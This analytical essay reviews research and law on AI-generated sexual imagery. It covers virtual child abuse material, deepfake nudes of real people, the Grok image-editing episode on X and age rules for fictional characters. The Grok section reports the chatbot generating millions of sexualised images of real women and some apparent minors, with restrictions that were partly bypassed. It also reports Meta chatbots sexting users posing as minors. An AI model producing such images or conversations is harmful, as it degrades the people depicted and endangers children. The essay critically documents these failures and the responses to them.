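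Christensen, Moritz and Pearson made a similar case in 2021. The campaign group Culture Reframed's summary, *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material*, quotes their claim that virtual material does not prevent offending and can act "as a progressive addiction". They argued that users build up a tolerance, and that people who start with virtual material may become more desensitised than those who start by abusing real children.

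Their paper is theoretical, and its weakest step is the assumption that people who use virtual material develop in the same way as people who use images of real abuse. That may be true, but the dispute is about whether the two groups differ. They also describe the claim about desensitisation only as "not, therefore, illogical", which is a weak endorsement.

Christensen and Vickery later studied actual offenders using 25 newspaper articles published between 2019 and 2022. Most cases involved both virtual material and images of real children, and only seven involved virtual material alone. In about a quarter of cases, the offender had an earlier conviction, always for a sexual offence against a child. One man with a large collection of computer-generated and cartoon files said he could see himself going on to worse offences.

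His statement deserves to be taken seriously, but the articles can't show how common his experience is. Newspapers report on people the police have caught, so they are much less likely to cover someone who viewed virtual material for years without committing any other offence. The articles also seldom reveal which kind of material came first.

### Asking people who use abuse material

Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, surveyed people whom the police had mostly not caught. When someone typed a known search term for CSAM into certain dark-web search engines, the site showed a link to an anonymous survey instead of results. Of the 1,546 respondents analyzed, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing such material, including those who did so only rarely. About 10% did so weekly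 or nearly every time. Some 58% said they had at some point feared that viewing it might lead them to sexual acts against a child or another person.

These alarming figures make it hard to argue that the material keeps most of its users away from children. They don't show how many of the 42% would have sought contact anyway, because the survey had no comparison group of people with the same attractions who did not use CSAM. It also asked about existing abuse material, without separating out AI-generated images. The survey's opening page received 108,330 visits, about 70 for every respondent in the final analysis, and people who were worried about themselves may have been more willing to finish it.

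Respondents' search frequency was the best predictor of seeking contact, which 23% of occasional users and 61% of daily users had done. The difference could reflect escalation, but people with a stronger attraction to children would probably both search more and seek contact more.

The length of time people had been searching is a slightly better test, because tolerance should build up over the years. Of those who had searched for four weeks or less, 29% had sought contact, compared with 52% at one to six months, 53% at a year, 41% at two years and 47% at five years or more. The lack of a steady rise is a little surprising if tolerance is the main cause, especially since long-term users had had far more time to seek contact. After adjusting for other factors, Insoll and colleagues found slightly more contact-seeking among those who had searched for five years or more. People who had stopped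 using the material or gone to prison would be missing from that group.

In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on fictional sexual material, such as stories, drawings, virtual characters and dolls. They found very little data on its use by people attracted to children. They concluded that research in related fields appeared to show "no meaningful associations" between fictional material and sexual aggression.

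That conclusion is stronger than the evidence they describe supports. They call the research on pornography conflicting, and they report that people's sexual fantasies and behaviour correspond reasonably well. The most relevant study they cite found that, among people attracted to children, those who owned childlike dolls expressed less inclination to abuse than those who did not. It is one of the few results that favour substitution, but the study relied on self-reports and did not assign the dolls at random, so owners may have differed from non-owners before they acquired the dolls.

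Lievesley and colleagues and Ó Ciardha and colleagues both use the psychologist Michael Seto's model of sexual offending. In this model, a person offends when a motive, such as attraction to children, combines with something that makes acting on it easier, such as drunkenness or being alone with a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues use the model to explain how generated material could make offending easier. Lievesley and colleagues point out that the material could equally give the motive another outlet. The model is useful for designing studies, but it can't predict which effect is larger.

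### Three groups of men

*Examining Attitudes Conducive to Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (Salter, Whitten and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring normalisation itself. Salter and colleagues surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2022, asking them to rate 25 statements about online child abuse from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to sort the men into groups with similar patterns of answers.

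They found three groups. In the table, "interest" means a man reported sexual interest in children but no online offence, and "offending" means he reported online sexual exploitation of someone under 18. The odds ratios compare each group with the largest one.

| | Low endorsement | "Normalisation/blame diffusion" | "Denial of abusiveness" and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 79.8% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
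| Interest only | 2.6% | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| Offending | 4.5% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Odds ratio, interest only | 1 | 10.47 | 13.88 |
| Odds ratio, offending | 1 | 2.18 | 14.18 |

The share of men who reported offending was about seven and a half times as high in the group that denied the abuse was harmful as in the largest group. The odds ratio is larger, at 14, because it leaves out men who reported sexual interest only. For every 100 men who reported neither interest nor offending, about 71 reported offending in the first group and about five in the largest. Salter and colleagues write in their discussion that one in five men in the normalisation group had offended, but their table gives 7.6%, and one in five is the share with sexual interest only.

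Salter and colleagues suggest that men may move from normalising abuse to denying that it is harmful as they begin to offend. As they acknowledge, they surveyed each man only once, so they can't show that anyone's views changed. A man may also adopt an excuse after an offence. They also counted flirting online with anyone under 18 as offending, which may have included some lawful contact, such as between an 18-year-old and a 17-year-old.

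There is a more basic problem with the normalisation group. All five statements that define it are reverse-coded, meaning that disagreement counts as support for abuse. One of them is that it is always wrong to pay to watch sexual activity with a child on a webcam. A man who rushes through the survey and ticks "strongly disagree" 25 times will appear to reject every claim that abuse is harmless, but also to normalise abuse as strongly as the survey allows. The normalisation group has the same profile, with the lowest support for the excuses and the highest for normalisation.

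The group's answers also seem inconsistent. About a fifth said they would have sexual contact with a child if nobody would find out, yet only 2.6% said they would watch a webcam sex show by someone under 18, slightly fewer than in the largest group. Men who weren't reading closely could produce this result more easily than men with a settled view. Salter and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or admitted to answering dishonestly, which must have helped, but one check halfway through a survey won't catch everyone. They don't list careless answers among the study's limitations.

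The wording of the statement about computer-generated images adds to the doubt. In the published version, drawn, cartoon or computer-generated sexual imagery of children "is not wrong", and the statement is marked as reverse-coded. If the men saw that wording, those who condemned the images were scored as normalising them. Yet answers to this statement closely follow answers to the other four, so either the published wording is a misprint for "is wrong" or many men did not read carefully.

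Some men could also have been placed in the group that denied harm because they agreed with everything. Its members were more likely than the largest group to report using every one of the 11 social networks in the survey, as people who say yes to everything would be. Still, their views are consistent, since a man can sincerely believe that looking at a picture hurts nobody and that paying for live abuse is wrong. The link between denying harm and offending is therefore more believable than the existence of a separate normalisation group. Salter and colleagues could check both by rerunning the analysis without anyone who gave nearly the same answer throughout.

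The survey can't be used against the substitution hypothesis either. One of its "restrictive stereotypes" is the statement that some people look at sexual images of children to prevent themselves from abusing children offline. The survey treats agreement with this statement as belief in a myth, but the dispute is over whether it is true of anyone.

### The law on realistic images

In Britain, a sexual image of a child can be illegal even if no real child was involved. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent "pseudo-photographs" as well as photographs, so making, possessing or distributing a realistic generated image is already a crime. A separate law covers drawings and cartoons.

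Parliament has now extended the law to the tools used to make these images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new offence of adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI generator of child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This lets police act against someone who has such a generator but no images.

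The offence's start date is less clear. *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences what is already in force*, a guide by the training firm Datalaw, says that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and that a second set of its offences took effect on 29 June, while many others had no start date yet. In August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the image-generator section for England and Wales as "prospective", or not yet in force, though the website warns that its text may be out of date.

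In the EU, the ban that began on 2 December 2026 applies to AI systems that generate CSAM, while each country's law still determines whether possessing an image is a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in early 2026 that these laws differed and that a new directive was being negotiated. The proposal could make generated CSAM a crime throughout the EU, but national governments wanted an exemption for "personal use". This exemption would protect the private use that defenders of substitution have in mind, but also any private use that leads to more serious harm.

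In the United States, the law depends much more on whether the child is real. Federal prosecutors can use the laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) if an image depicts a real child, but must rely on obscenity law if it is wholly generated. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) notes that the Constitution limits such prosecutions. By early 2026, 45 states had passed laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM.

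A US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, but not its production. That distinction made more sense when one person took a picture and another kept it than it does now, when someone who generates an image at home for private use both produces and possesses it.

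## Sexual images of real people, famous and private

Most generated sexual images of adults show something that never happened. The woman in the picture never undressed, and the body isn't hers. Victims can still lose several things when someone makes and spreads such an image, and only some of these losses depend on anyone believing it.

### What a false image does to someone

Suppose someone turns a teacher's staff photograph into a nude and sends it round her school. Some pupils think it is real, so it damages her reputation much as a false rumour would, and the school can try to correct it. Other pupils know it is fake and pass it on because they enjoy seeing her humiliated. A correction would not stop them, and she still has to teach them. Even if no pupil had seen the picture, whoever made it used her for a sexual purpose without her consent.

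Labelling an image as AI-made therefore protects the reputation of the woman depicted but does little else for her. The same is true of rules about deception, such as OpenAI's likeness rule.

Some people make these images without expecting to fool anyone. In January 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to depict women in bikinis decorated with swastikas, and Futurism reported that one of the women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU's nudification ban through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* that nudification apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people.

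In the best-known interview study of the harm, published in 2021, the legal scholar Clare McGlynn and colleagues spoke to 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing sexual images of someone without consent. Fontana and colleagues summarise the finding as harm that goes beyond immediate distress to "social rupture, isolation, and existential threat". Rupture here means a break in the victim's life that changes their relationships with friends and family and even their sense of self. Victims may also find it hard to regard the abuse as over, because copies can resurface at any time.

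These interviews show what the harm can be like, but not how common each effect is, because they cover only 75 people who agreed to talk about it. The study also covers real photographs and came out before today's image generators. Some of its findings should apply to fakes, which can resurface just as photographs can. Others may not, because someone whose former partner publishes a private picture has been betrayed by a person they trusted, while the maker of a fake may be a stranger.

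Withdrawal from public life is harder to study because a person who decides not to stand for election leaves no record of the reason. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how exposed sitting politicians are. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

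In that result, "associated" covers more than confirmed images. Shultz and colleagues found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women, or roughly 3% of the women. Another 22 members had pages on sites that placed a link to a nudification app beside their biography or portrait. Many of the remaining results were old search entries for pages that might no longer exist or might never have held an image. A page that invites strangers to undress a named politician is still serious, but it is different from a picture. The search also can't show whether any member spoke less in public or thought about leaving politics as a result.

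### An image that nobody else sees

Suppose a man uses software to make a nude picture of a colleague, looks at it alone and deletes it the same evening. She never finds out, and her reputation is unharmed. Making the picture seems wrong, yet few people would say he had wronged her if he had only imagined her naked. It is hard to name a difference between the picture and the fantasy when nobody else is affected. The philosopher Carl Öhman calls this problem the "pervert's dilemma".

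One difference is that other people can find a file. He may delete it, but he may also lose his phone, quarrel with her or decide to show a friend, and the service that made the picture may have kept a copy. She bears all of this risk without having agreed to it. This is a good reason to object to nearly every real case, but it doesn't explain what is wrong when he deletes the picture and no copy survives.

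Most people think that a man who secretly films a colleague in the shower wrongs her even if he destroys the film and she never learns of it. So a person can be wronged without knowing it, and a generated sexual image may wrong someone in the same way. This comparison will not persuade someone who thinks hidden filming is wrong only because it violates privacy, since the film reveals something true that the colleague had kept private, while a generated image shows only what a model predicted.

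Öhman answers by considering sexual deepfakes as a practice, rather than looking at one man and one picture. Most are made by men and depict women, and the practice helps to degrade women as a group in a way that ordinary fantasy does not. This explains why a society might object to the practice, but it makes the colleague's complaint rather indirect, because the complaint then depends on harm to women as a group. She would probably say that the man used her face without permission.

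Making the image without sharing it therefore still seems wrong, though less wrong than sharing it. The case for letting a company refuse to make the image is much stronger than the case for punishing the man, because, as with images of children, the company can't know what he will do with the file.

### Whether fame makes a difference

Face-swapping software used to need hundreds of pictures of its target, which put celebrities at particular risk and gave some protection to private people, who had few photographs online. Current editing models need only one photograph. Anyone with a profile picture can now become a target, so fame matters much less to whether someone can make the image.

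Fame affects how far a fake sexual image spreads. The fakes of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views, which a picture of a private person rarely does. But most of those viewers already knew of Swift, and news outlets reported that the images were fake. A fake of a classroom assistant may reach only 200 people, but she knows them, and for some of them it may be the first result when they search her name.

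Fame also brings help, as when X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Ordinary complaints have fared worse. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues, who reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but over three weeks it removed none of the others. A celebrity's lawyer would know to use the copyright route if the client owned the original photograph, but a young victim without a lawyer probably wouldn't, and somebody else may own the copyright.

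None of these differences means that the people shown consented. People who seek public office accept that strangers will examine their voting record and make fun of their speeches, but they have not agreed to be shown naked. An actor who performs a nude scene agrees only to that scene, usually after negotiating in detail what the camera will show, and a performer who sells explicit videos agrees only to those videos. If consent to one sexual image counted as consent to all later ones, performers in pornography would have no protection.

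### Political caricature

Public figures have to put up with ridicule, including crude ridicule. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress over a magazine's mock advertisement in which he appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Falwell was a public figure, and no reasonable reader would take the parody as a statement of fact. The judges worried that a rule against "outrageous" material would let juries punish speakers whose views they disliked, and they pointed to the long history of unkind political cartoons.

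A cartoonist might draw a finance minister as the naked emperor from Hans Christian Andersen's story, followed by officials admiring the new budget. The nudity is a comment on the budget, and readers can tell that the drawing doesn't show the minister's body. If someone instead generates a lifelike nude of the minister lying on a bed, it is hard to find any comment on the minister's work in the image. Adding a caption about the budget would only be an excuse for a pornographic image.

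A useful test is whether the joke would still work if the picture were drawn or the politician were clothed. The emperor cartoon needs the nudity but not the realism. Most political jokes need neither, so a ban on realistic nudes of politicians would restrict very little satire. There will be exceptions, such as a photorealistic video that mocks a politician's hypocrisy about a sex scandal, and a rule based on realism will treat some of them unfairly.

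Milder images are harder to judge. Fontana and colleagues give the example of a request to put Donald Trump in a "gothic bunny costume." The requester may have wanted to make a powerful man look ridiculous, as caricaturists do, or may have wanted a sexualised picture of him, or both. The picture is realistic but need not expose any intimate part. There is a fairly good case for allowing such an edit as ridicule when it shows a head of government. The same edit of a local councillor unknown outside the town looks much more like bullying.

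### Grok and X, December 2025 to January 2026

After xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, any X user could reply to someone's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the edited version in the same thread. From late December, users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually. On 6 January, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported criticism from governments around the world.

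X made two changes. The first, on 9 January, limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Futurism pointed out that anyone who paid could still use the undressing function, while Grok's web version reportedly still produced graphic images for free. Charging discourages casual use and may give the company a payment record that helps identify an offender, but it also meant that X earned money from the people who kept using the tool.

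On 14 January X announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothing. The restrictions applied on X, but the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people afterwards, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The best-known estimate of what Grok produced before the restrictions comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It used AI-assisted analysis to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were classed as sexualised, which corresponds to about three million over the whole period. An estimated 23,000 of those three million appeared to show children.

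With a random sample of this size, chance alone would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is much less precise, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. The classifier's mistakes add further error, and it is hard to judge from a picture whether someone is seventeen or nineteen.

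A larger uncertainty is that the three million figure counts sexualised images rather than victims. The analysis went by what a picture looked like, so the figure may include pictures that people requested of themselves and pictures of people who don't exist.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a lower figure. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The two estimates are compatible because the newspaper left out men and aimed for a conservative minimum.

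The research group AI Forensics looked at images from a slightly earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed public figures.

### Grok after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected data from 19 February 2026, five weeks after the second set of restrictions, until 27 March. They had asked X for official access in late 2025, under a provision of EU law for researchers who study risks on large platforms, but X declined. They then used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times, and they say this probably broke X's rules.

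They collected about two million conversations and found 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image. The pictures were still available for 50,041 of these. A model that reads both text and images checked whether the user had explicitly asked for NSII and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those with available pictures. In 57 of the confirmed conversations the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some may have been consensual. Without these 57, the share is 2.94%.

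| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| The New York Times | Nine days from late December | Posts with sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Image conversations in which Grok carried out an explicit request for NSII | About 3% |

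The last row of the table counts something much narrower than the first three, so the figures don't show that the restrictions removed about 95% of the problem. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit could count in the first three rows but not in the fourth. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and they say they can't tell whether NSII became more or less common.

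Some decline is still likely, because fewer people could use the feature, X had added safeguards, and the craze that drove the requests in early January may have faded. X has the records from both periods and could settle the question by publishing counts made the same way for each.

The study shows that the restrictions failed to stop the abuse. X had said it would prevent edits that put real people in revealing clothing, yet 60% of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothes or more exposed skin. Cases occurred throughout the period and made up a few per cent of image conversations on most days and slightly more than 6% on the worst day.

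Repeat users were responsible for much of it. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, of whom 170 had made more than one such request and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. The study covered only a sample of Grok's replies, so those nine had presumably made many more requests than it recorded. Closing a handful of accounts would have been an easy and obvious first step, although about 44% of the cases came from people who appeared only once in the sample.

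About 86% of the abusive conversations had a single target, and 80.9% of all targets were feminine-presenting. Human reviewers who checked the model's judgements of gender presentation found them almost always correct. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult content creators 6.2% and politicians 5.3%. The two people targeted most often, both American entertainers, appeared in only 28 conversations each. Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, was also among the most frequent named targets.

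The percentages for public roles are much less reliable than those for gender. The model assigned the right role in only 52% of the cases human reviewers checked, and the reviewers often disagreed about who counts as private. For example, a woman with 3,000 followers who posts recipes could be a private individual or a content creator. Fontana and colleagues consider the share of private individuals a conservative estimate, because some people in other groups may be private. That is plausible, but the model could also have labelled some minor public figures as private, so "nearly a quarter" is a rough guess.

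Counting some political jokes as abuse can't have inflated the overall rate by much, because excluding every image of a politician from the study would lower it only from 3% to about 2.9%.

### How regulators responded

Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Both had restored access by early February, after receiving assurances about safeguards. A block quickly stops new images within a country's borders, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for something else and does nothing about images already in circulation.

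California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The letter covered making the images as well as spreading them, a wider scope than the British regulator had.

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It called the restrictions of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, began its own inquiry (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*).

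The case was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then, the regulator had found that some pornography on X was available to users who had not proved they were adults. X fixed this, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. It had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which it must do before any final decision against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw their services or internet providers to block the site.

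Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange. The philosophers' question about unshared images therefore mattered in practice. Ofcom could investigate images on X, where Grok published each one as it made it, but not in the app, where a user could make the same image privately.

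The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that there was still no outcome on 3 December. By then X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. One described the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because it is either part of X or a related system.

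X's omission of Grok from its risk assessment is the strongest evidence in Vergnolle's case, because these assessments are of little use if a company can leave out its riskiest feature. The article also states that users generated and spread "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but this figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's central estimate, not a minimum. In addition, a picture that looks like a sexualised child does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM.

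Eleven months is a long time for victims to wait. Regulators have to gather evidence and let the company reply, partly because a court would probably overturn a decision made without these steps. A quick decision matters less to someone whose picture has already spread, but a company deciding whether to launch a similar feature next month will notice that nobody has been fined yet.

### Laws on publishing, making and supplying

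The main American federal statute, the Take It Down Act, became law in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic pictures. When the victim is an adult, offenders face up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must also show that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern.

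Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This should help with the kind of failure that Qiwei and colleagues found on X, because victims no longer depend on the platform's goodwill. Critics object that the Act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith but has no procedure for people whose posts are removed. A platform that receives a doubtful complaint about a satirical picture therefore has good reason to delete the picture.

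The Act punishes publication, so a man who makes a fake nude of his colleague and keeps it to himself doesn't break it. He would probably commit an offence in England and Wales, where making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since early 2026. The British government also promised to outlaw nudification tools, and chose the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to do it. Many of that Act's offences had no start date when it became law.

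In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in Britain that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now also has a 48-hour removal rule, whereas the EU sets no fixed deadline.

The EU concentrates on the systems that make the images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists what legislators agreed in May. Companies may not offer an AI system whose purpose is to create such content, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also covers those who deploy such systems. The clause on safety measures matters most in a case like Grok's. Grok was not built solely to undress people, so a ban limited to purpose-built apps would not have covered it, even though it was behind the largest known outbreak of these images.

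Euronews (2026) describes the ban as applying to users who create false intimate content as well as to the companies, but this is less certain for private individuals. As first adopted, the AI Act, which contains the ban, exempted people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. If that exemption applies here, the man with the picture of his colleague might be outside the ban even though the company that supplied the tool is covered. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Victims can already complain to national authorities or go to court.

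All these laws cover nudity or sexual acts, with small variations. Much of what Fontana and colleagues recorded was milder. Only 42% of the confirmed conversations included a request to remove clothing or otherwise expose more of the body, and some of those requests went no further than opening a shirt. Most of the resulting pictures probably show no intimate parts, so they would fall outside both the EU ban and the Take It Down Act. If strangers generate a picture of a woman in a fetish costume and post it where her followers can see it, she may have no remedy except the platform's rules.

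One reason to draw the legal line at nudity is that a criminal offence has to be clear enough for people to know when they are committing it. "Sexualised" is a matter of degree, and even the study's trained reviewers disagreed about it. A platform can apply a broader rule, because nobody goes to prison if the rule is too strict. It can refuse to alter a stranger's clothing in a photograph without deciding whether the result would be a crime.

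### Whether the laws reduce the abuse

Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the new American law had suppressed activity on three forums where people share or request NSII. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, they found that it had not. The result is not very surprising, because a forum user who uses a false name and lives outside the United States has little to fear from an American prosecutor.

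Cuevas and Ribeiro released the study in February 2026, three months before platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours, so it measures only how people reacted to the new crime and the publicity around it. One of the largest deepfake pornography sites also closed in the month the Act became law, and its users may have moved to other forums. Activity on the three forums could therefore have held steady or grown even as the total across all sites fell. The study makes it hard to claim that the law frightened people into stopping, but it can't show how many images there would have been without the law.

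Displacement is also a problem for proposals to pressure the companies that keep these sites running. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve, and want search engines to drop all results from domains the authorities have seized. In their audit, 26 members of the European Parliament still appeared in search results for domains that no longer worked. Removing those results is easy and harms nobody. Cutting off a live site is also worthwhile, even if its most determined users go elsewhere, because a schoolboy who finds nothing on the first page of a search may not look further.

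## Sexual content about fictional characters

A fictional character, such as a cartoon princess, cannot feel humiliation or give consent, so any harm from sexual content about her falls on someone else. The content could harm the actor who voices her, the company that owns the character, a child who searches for her and finds it, or people in general if it makes abuse seem normal. These harms have little in common, so a rule that addresses the actor's complaint may not protect the child.

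### Who could be harmed

The actor's complaint is the easiest to establish because it concerns a real person. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had held sexual conversations in the voices of actors such as Judi Dench and Kristen Bell. Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the actors' contracts restricted such use. Bell played Princess Anna in Disney's film *Frozen*. According to Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*, the chatbot reportedly used her voice as Anna in romantic roleplay and addressed one user in Bell's voice as a twelve-year-old boy. Bell has the same complaint when the speaker is called Anna, because the voice is still hers. Similarly, a lifelike picture of a film character is a picture of the actor in costume. If an animator invented the character's face, no performer has this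 complaint.

The company that owns a character can lose money and goodwill when others make sexual content about that character. But the company could object equally to an unlicensed chatbot that used the character to sell insurance, and it could resolve either objection by granting a licence. Copyright also expires. *Winnie-the-Pooh*, the 1926 book that introduced the donkey Eeyore, is already in the public domain in the United States, so anyone there may write about that version of him. Sexual content about him can still be unsuitable for a child who comes across it.

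Familiar characters attract children, which is a better reason for limits. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI, which hosts many chatbots modelled on characters that children like. Adult researchers posed as children in 50 hours of conversation with 50 chatbots, and ParentsTogether Action logged 669 harmful replies, 296 of them involving grooming or sexual exploitation. The count shows that the service's safeguards often failed to stop such replies, but not how often an ordinary child receives them, because the researchers chose the chatbots and wrote the children's messages.

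Christensen and Vickery repeat a warning that abusers could use sexual images of a child's favourite cartoon character, even images made for adults, to make abuse seem normal to the child. They give no figures on how often this happens. The images don't have to look real to pose this danger.

The claim about society has the least evidence. Salter and colleagues measured beliefs that excuse online abuse, but they did not ask how much sexual fiction the men had seen or read. Christensen and Vickery describe an offender who ran servers for abuse material and argued that federal authorities had better things to do than "go after cartoons", but one man's use of this excuse can't show that cartoons gave him the idea.

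### Guessing the age of someone who does not exist

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bans sexual content about minors, including invented characters, so the model may have to judge a character's age. The user who asks for the story about a pupil and a teacher calls the pupil "a high-school freshman" without giving an age. American freshmen are usually 14 or 15, and OpenAI expects the model to infer this. OpenAI's current usage policies do not mention fiction, but its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) makes clear that the company bans users who try to obtain such stories.

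Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the chatbot Claude, forbids sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". It defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of local law. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* states that the ban also applies to app developers. Anthropic also prohibits explicit sexual content about adults, so an explicit scene breaks its rules even if the model misjudges a character's age.

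All these rules depend on the character's age, not the intended audience. They treat an adult character from a film for small children like any other adult. If a service allows erotica, only copyright and the service's age checks can prevent a child from getting a sexual version of that character.

A service that allows erotica also has to distinguish carefully between adult characters and minors. JanitorAI, a character-chat service restricted to adults, sets out an unusually detailed test in *Minor Related Content*, last edited in June 2026. It bans characters under 18 even from innocent stories, although a child may appear briefly in the background. Creators must state that a character is an adult, but reviewers also look for signs of a minor, such as a guardian, compulsory schooling, the word "teenager" or heavy emphasis on innocence. A character that "gives the overall impression of being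 a minor" is treated as one, whatever its stated age.

Suppose a user submits a character named Ilse, an elf librarian aged 312. Her age doesn't show that she is an adult, because elves are fictional and have no established rate of aging. A reviewer has to check whether she has colleagues, pays rent and looks like a grown woman in her picture. If she has a guardian and goes to primary school instead, she counts as a minor despite her stated age. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines*, from October 2025, rule out a character who "stopped growing at age 12" for the same reason.

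Adult characters drawn to look young also fail the test. JanitorAI bans a drawing style that gives characters childlike bodies "regardless of stated age". Caveduck, another character service, rejects sexual depictions of a supposed adult whose face, clothes or overall design resembles a minor's.

Such rules will sometimes flag characters who resemble real adults. Some adults with intellectual disabilities have guardians, and many women are petite. JanitorAI lists six kinds of warning sign and treats any inconsistency that casts doubt on a character's age as a violation. If each sign appeared independently in 5% of adult characters, about 26% of them would show at least one. Nobody has published the true rates. Wrongly rejecting an adult character seems acceptable because the creator can usually redraw her, though losing an account over such a mistake would be harsher.

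xAI chose a more permissive starting point for Grok. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reports that the company's instructions forbid helping anyone who clearly intends to exploit children sexually. But xAI also instructs Grok to "assume good intent" and adds that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage". As a point about English this is correct, because nineteen-year-olds are teenagers. As a default for sexual images it is careless, since the model could simply require an unmistakable adult.

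Fans also rewrite young characters as adults, and characters sometimes grow up in the original work, as Harry Potter does by the end of the last book, where he is a father of three. JanitorAI allows adult versions if the character has an adult's life, mind and appearance, and bars pictures from the character's younger years. If the adult version is unconvincing, JanitorAI treats the character as the original minor, which stops users from changing only the stated age. In June 2026 JanitorAI clarified that users may not make adult versions of real people under 18, whatever age they give the fictional version. OpenAI's rule on minors contains no example of a character rewritten as an adult, so the model has to decide such cases without one.

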